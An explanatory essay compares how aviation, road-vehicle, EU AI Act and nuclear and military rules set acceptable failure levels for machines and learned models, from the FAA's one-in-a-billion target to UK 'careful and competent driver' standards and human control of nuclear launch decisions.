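American rules for large aircraft require every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to be "extremely improbable". The regulation gives no number. The guidance that accompanies it, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, suggests about one in a billion per flight hour. It traces the number to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s and reasoned roughly as follows:

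1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so in a new design such accidents should happen no more than once in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If they share that allowance equally, each gets one in a billion.

The regulators added the third step because adding up every hazard was impractical. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of the guidance, explains that nobody could tell whether a design met the overall target without assessing all its systems. The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The resulting number began as an attempt to make new aircraft no less safe than existing ones.

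The one-in-a-billion figure also no longer matches FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows that the figure fits this definition for 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Some types now have thousands of aircraft in service. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, and all 100 failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, we would expect 45 catastrophic failures. FAA keeps the old figures because it considers the safety record of aircraft designed this way acceptable.

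Less serious failures have looser limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

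These limits apply to each failure condition, not to each part or to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so designers use backups. If two independent units each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, so each unit can be far less reliable than the pair.

No such limit applies to pilots. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so specialists judge whether a crew could reasonably notice a fault and respond in time. Machines have a strict numerical limit partly because engineers can count their failures.

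### Why software has to pass a process instead

Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump wears out. Software doesn't wear out, and a second copy of a program is no backup because it contains the same mistakes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) excluded software from its probability calculations because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. It is also impossible to test directly for a failure rate of one per billion hours.

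Regulators instead look at how the manufacturer wrote and checked the program. The usual guideline, DO-178, sorts software by the worst failure it could cause. In the version Rushby describes, software that could cause a catastrophe had to meet 66 objectives, and software at the lowest level with any objectives had to meet 28. One objective for the most critical software was to trace every requirement through to code and tests. People outside the development team had to do some of the checks.

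Rushby points out a puzzle here. The limits are failure rates, but the objectives are all about whether the code is correct, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. He favours an answer from other researchers, who treat the process as evidence that the software may be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure. Then

P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure, if not perfect).

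Suppose an assessor thinks a program has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any dangerous fault, and that a faulty version would fail once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours. The one in 1,000 is a personal judgement, but a demanding process gives the assessor some reason for it.

This reasoning fails for most learned models. If a network that recognises runways is wrong about one image in 10,000, it is certainly not perfect, so the first factor is 1 and the process contributes nothing to the calculation.

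The process also has a weakness with ordinary software. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software's specification was wrong, and Rushby had warned that most software errors start in the specification. Because the code met that specification, defenders of DO-178 can still say that their record stands. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react in time. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, which is one reason for the 2024 guidance.

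### What European regulators propose for learned models

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

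In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it gives no failure rate for a learned model. EASA asks for evidence about how the maker chose and labelled the training data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, how the model handles disturbances, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. The maker must also connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. If the assessment allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the maker will probably need a backup or a simple monitor, since nobody can show that the network alone is that reliable.

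EASA requires more evidence the more people rely on the system. If somebody independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. EASA rates AI from level 0, where it only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention. Until recently, the agency's guidance stopped at level 2, where the AI acts under human oversight. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that explores level 3, including operations with no person present. The draft is a step towards rules and doesn't license anyone to fly that way.

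### A careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer than they would be without them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

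The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a safety level "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that expecting no collisions is unrealistic, that nobody has defined a higher level in a measurable way, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same level, and that a stricter rule would delay the benefits. Kalra and Groves made much the same case against waiting.

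When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that cars could meet this one. Workshop participants accepted it more readily once they understood that it is higher than the average driver's standard.

The draft relies on driving behaviour rather than a crash rate: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. This is practical because an examiner can observe these behaviours before launch, whereas showing a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Dutch regulators are considering a similar comparison, with drivers who are good enough to start training as driving examiners.

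The UK government infers that if each self-driving vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is more reliable for people than for cars, because a short driving test reveals more about a person than about a learned model. The Act partly compensates by requiring the government to assess every year how self-driving vehicles perform, and crash records can show whether the inference was right. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government said it expected the remaining regulations by the second half of 2027.

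### Texas takes the company's word

Texas also requires companies to get authorisation, under a law passed in 2025, but lets them certify themselves. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, a company provides a written statement that its vehicles:

- can obey traffic law;
- carry a recording device;
- comply with federal law;
- can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping safely, if the driving system fails;
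- have a valid registration and title;
- have as much insurance as the law requires.

None of these involves comparing the car with a human driver. A company could truthfully sign the statement for a car that crashes twice as often as people do, because a car can be able to obey the law without obeying it reliably. The insurance requirement partly serves the same purpose as Britain's safety standard, since a company whose cars crash often will pay more. That is weak protection if the victim's injuries cost more than the policy covers, or if nobody outside the company can find out what happened.

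The law lets companies start sooner and gives regulators real driving records to judge, but other road users bear the risk while those records accumulate. In the poll, by a group that campaigns for safer autonomous vehicles, 36% of people in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the vehicles safe. At least 80% in each city wanted companies to report every collision. The group has an interest in such answers, but they suggest that many Texans would have wanted more than a signed statement.

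### A general law without a number

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, policing and border control. Article 15 requires systems used for these purposes to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act doesn't define "appropriate", but it requires the maker to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Article 14 requires makers to design the systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias. They don't have to approve each decision, so the Act allows delegation under supervision. It is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act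 sets no numerical standard for the system itself. Experiments on supervision give reason to doubt that either general oversight or confirmation by two people will catch most errors.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Levy and Perl object that neither the Act nor any other major framework quantifies acceptable risk, and propose their statistical certificate to fill the gap. But a single number for everything the Act covers would make little sense, because an error rate of 1% might be excellent for sorting job applications and terrible for controlling a power station. Sector bodies know how much harm a failure does in their field and how often people fail, and they can set targets for particular kinds of error, like the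 separate sensitivity and specificity targets in the trial of the eye-screening device IDx-DR. The Act already leaves most rules for cars and aircraft to their own regulators, and EASA's proposal results from that choice.

Many of the listed uses have no equivalent of EASA, with investigators and decades of accident reports. If an employer's software rejects an applicant, nobody learns how she would have done in the job, so nobody can tell whether the rejection was a mistake. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who found that providers largely certify their own compliance. Where no sector body sets a required level of accuracy, the provider may decide what level is appropriate.

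### Decisions that states refuse to delegate

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was not a treaty and set no error rate below which a machine could take over. In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control.

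Poor reliability alone could justify this refusal. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm once a century. About 91% of its alarms will be false. To cut that to 1%, the system would have to raise a false alarm only about once in 100,000 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 years without a false alarm. These numbers are invented, but real systems have raised false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

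But nobody has shown that people meet this standard either. Petrov's one good decision is little evidence of how often officers or presidents would make the wrong one. If reliability were the only issue, it would be fair to conclude that the evidence doesn't favour either side.

Even if engineers proved that a missile-warning system never raises a false alarm, a leader would still have to decide whether to respond to an attack by killing millions of people. There is no agreed correct answer to that question, so there is no error rate to measure. People also want somebody with lawful authority to make the decision and be accountable for it. Better reliability could justify giving the machine a larger part in detecting an attack, but these reasons for keeping the launch decision with a person would remain.

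Elsewhere in the armed forces, decisions to refuse automatic control depend more on reliability. Navies already use guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the target is easy to define and a sailor may be too slow. For other weapons, a 2023 American directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Evidence on how often a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers could reasonably change what counts as appropriate.

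In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is "no longer an adequate response" to military AI. They focus mostly on software that helps headquarters make decisions. They argue that more oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse if the organisation around it stays the same. They want armed forces to change their training, command structures and headquarters so that commanders know enough to challenge a system as well as work with it.

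Balis and O'Neill base their argument on published research and interviews, not on tests of command systems, and build on an earlier report from the defence company QinetiQ. They warn convincingly that a commander's signature adds little if she can't judge what she is signing, but they don't show that removing her would be safe. They also leave ethics and law aside, so they don't address who should answer for a decision to kill.

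### Which rule goes with which conditions

These rules take four main forms, and each suits different conditions.

| Form of rule | Example | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | Failures of aircraft systems | The harm is clear, parts have long records, and backups fail independently |
| Comparison with a competent person | Self-driving cars in Britain | People already do the task under licence, and an examiner can watch it |
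| Required process | Aircraft software, high-risk AI in the EU | Nobody can measure the failure rate beforehand, but somebody can inspect the maker's work |
| Prohibition | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A mistake is irreversible, there is no agreed right answer, and somebody must answer for the choice |

Texas relies mainly on a promise and an insurance policy. That suits harms that money can repair, provided that companies report their crashes honestly.

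The right form of requirement can change as evidence accumulates. Before launch, a British examiner can only compare a self-driving car's behaviour with a good driver's. After the cars have driven a few hundred million miles, the government could set a maximum rate of serious injuries and check every year whether they meet it. A learned model in an aircraft may need both a numerical target for the function it serves and a required process for the model.

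General-purpose AI agents don't fit well into the table because they have no fixed task for which to set a rate, and no licensed profession does everything they do. The remaining option is to require a process, such as the safety cases that OpenAI has introduced for its own models. For aircraft software, the process includes checks by people outside the development team and oversight by a regulator that can refuse a licence, whereas at OpenAI the company's own managers decide whether to give approval.
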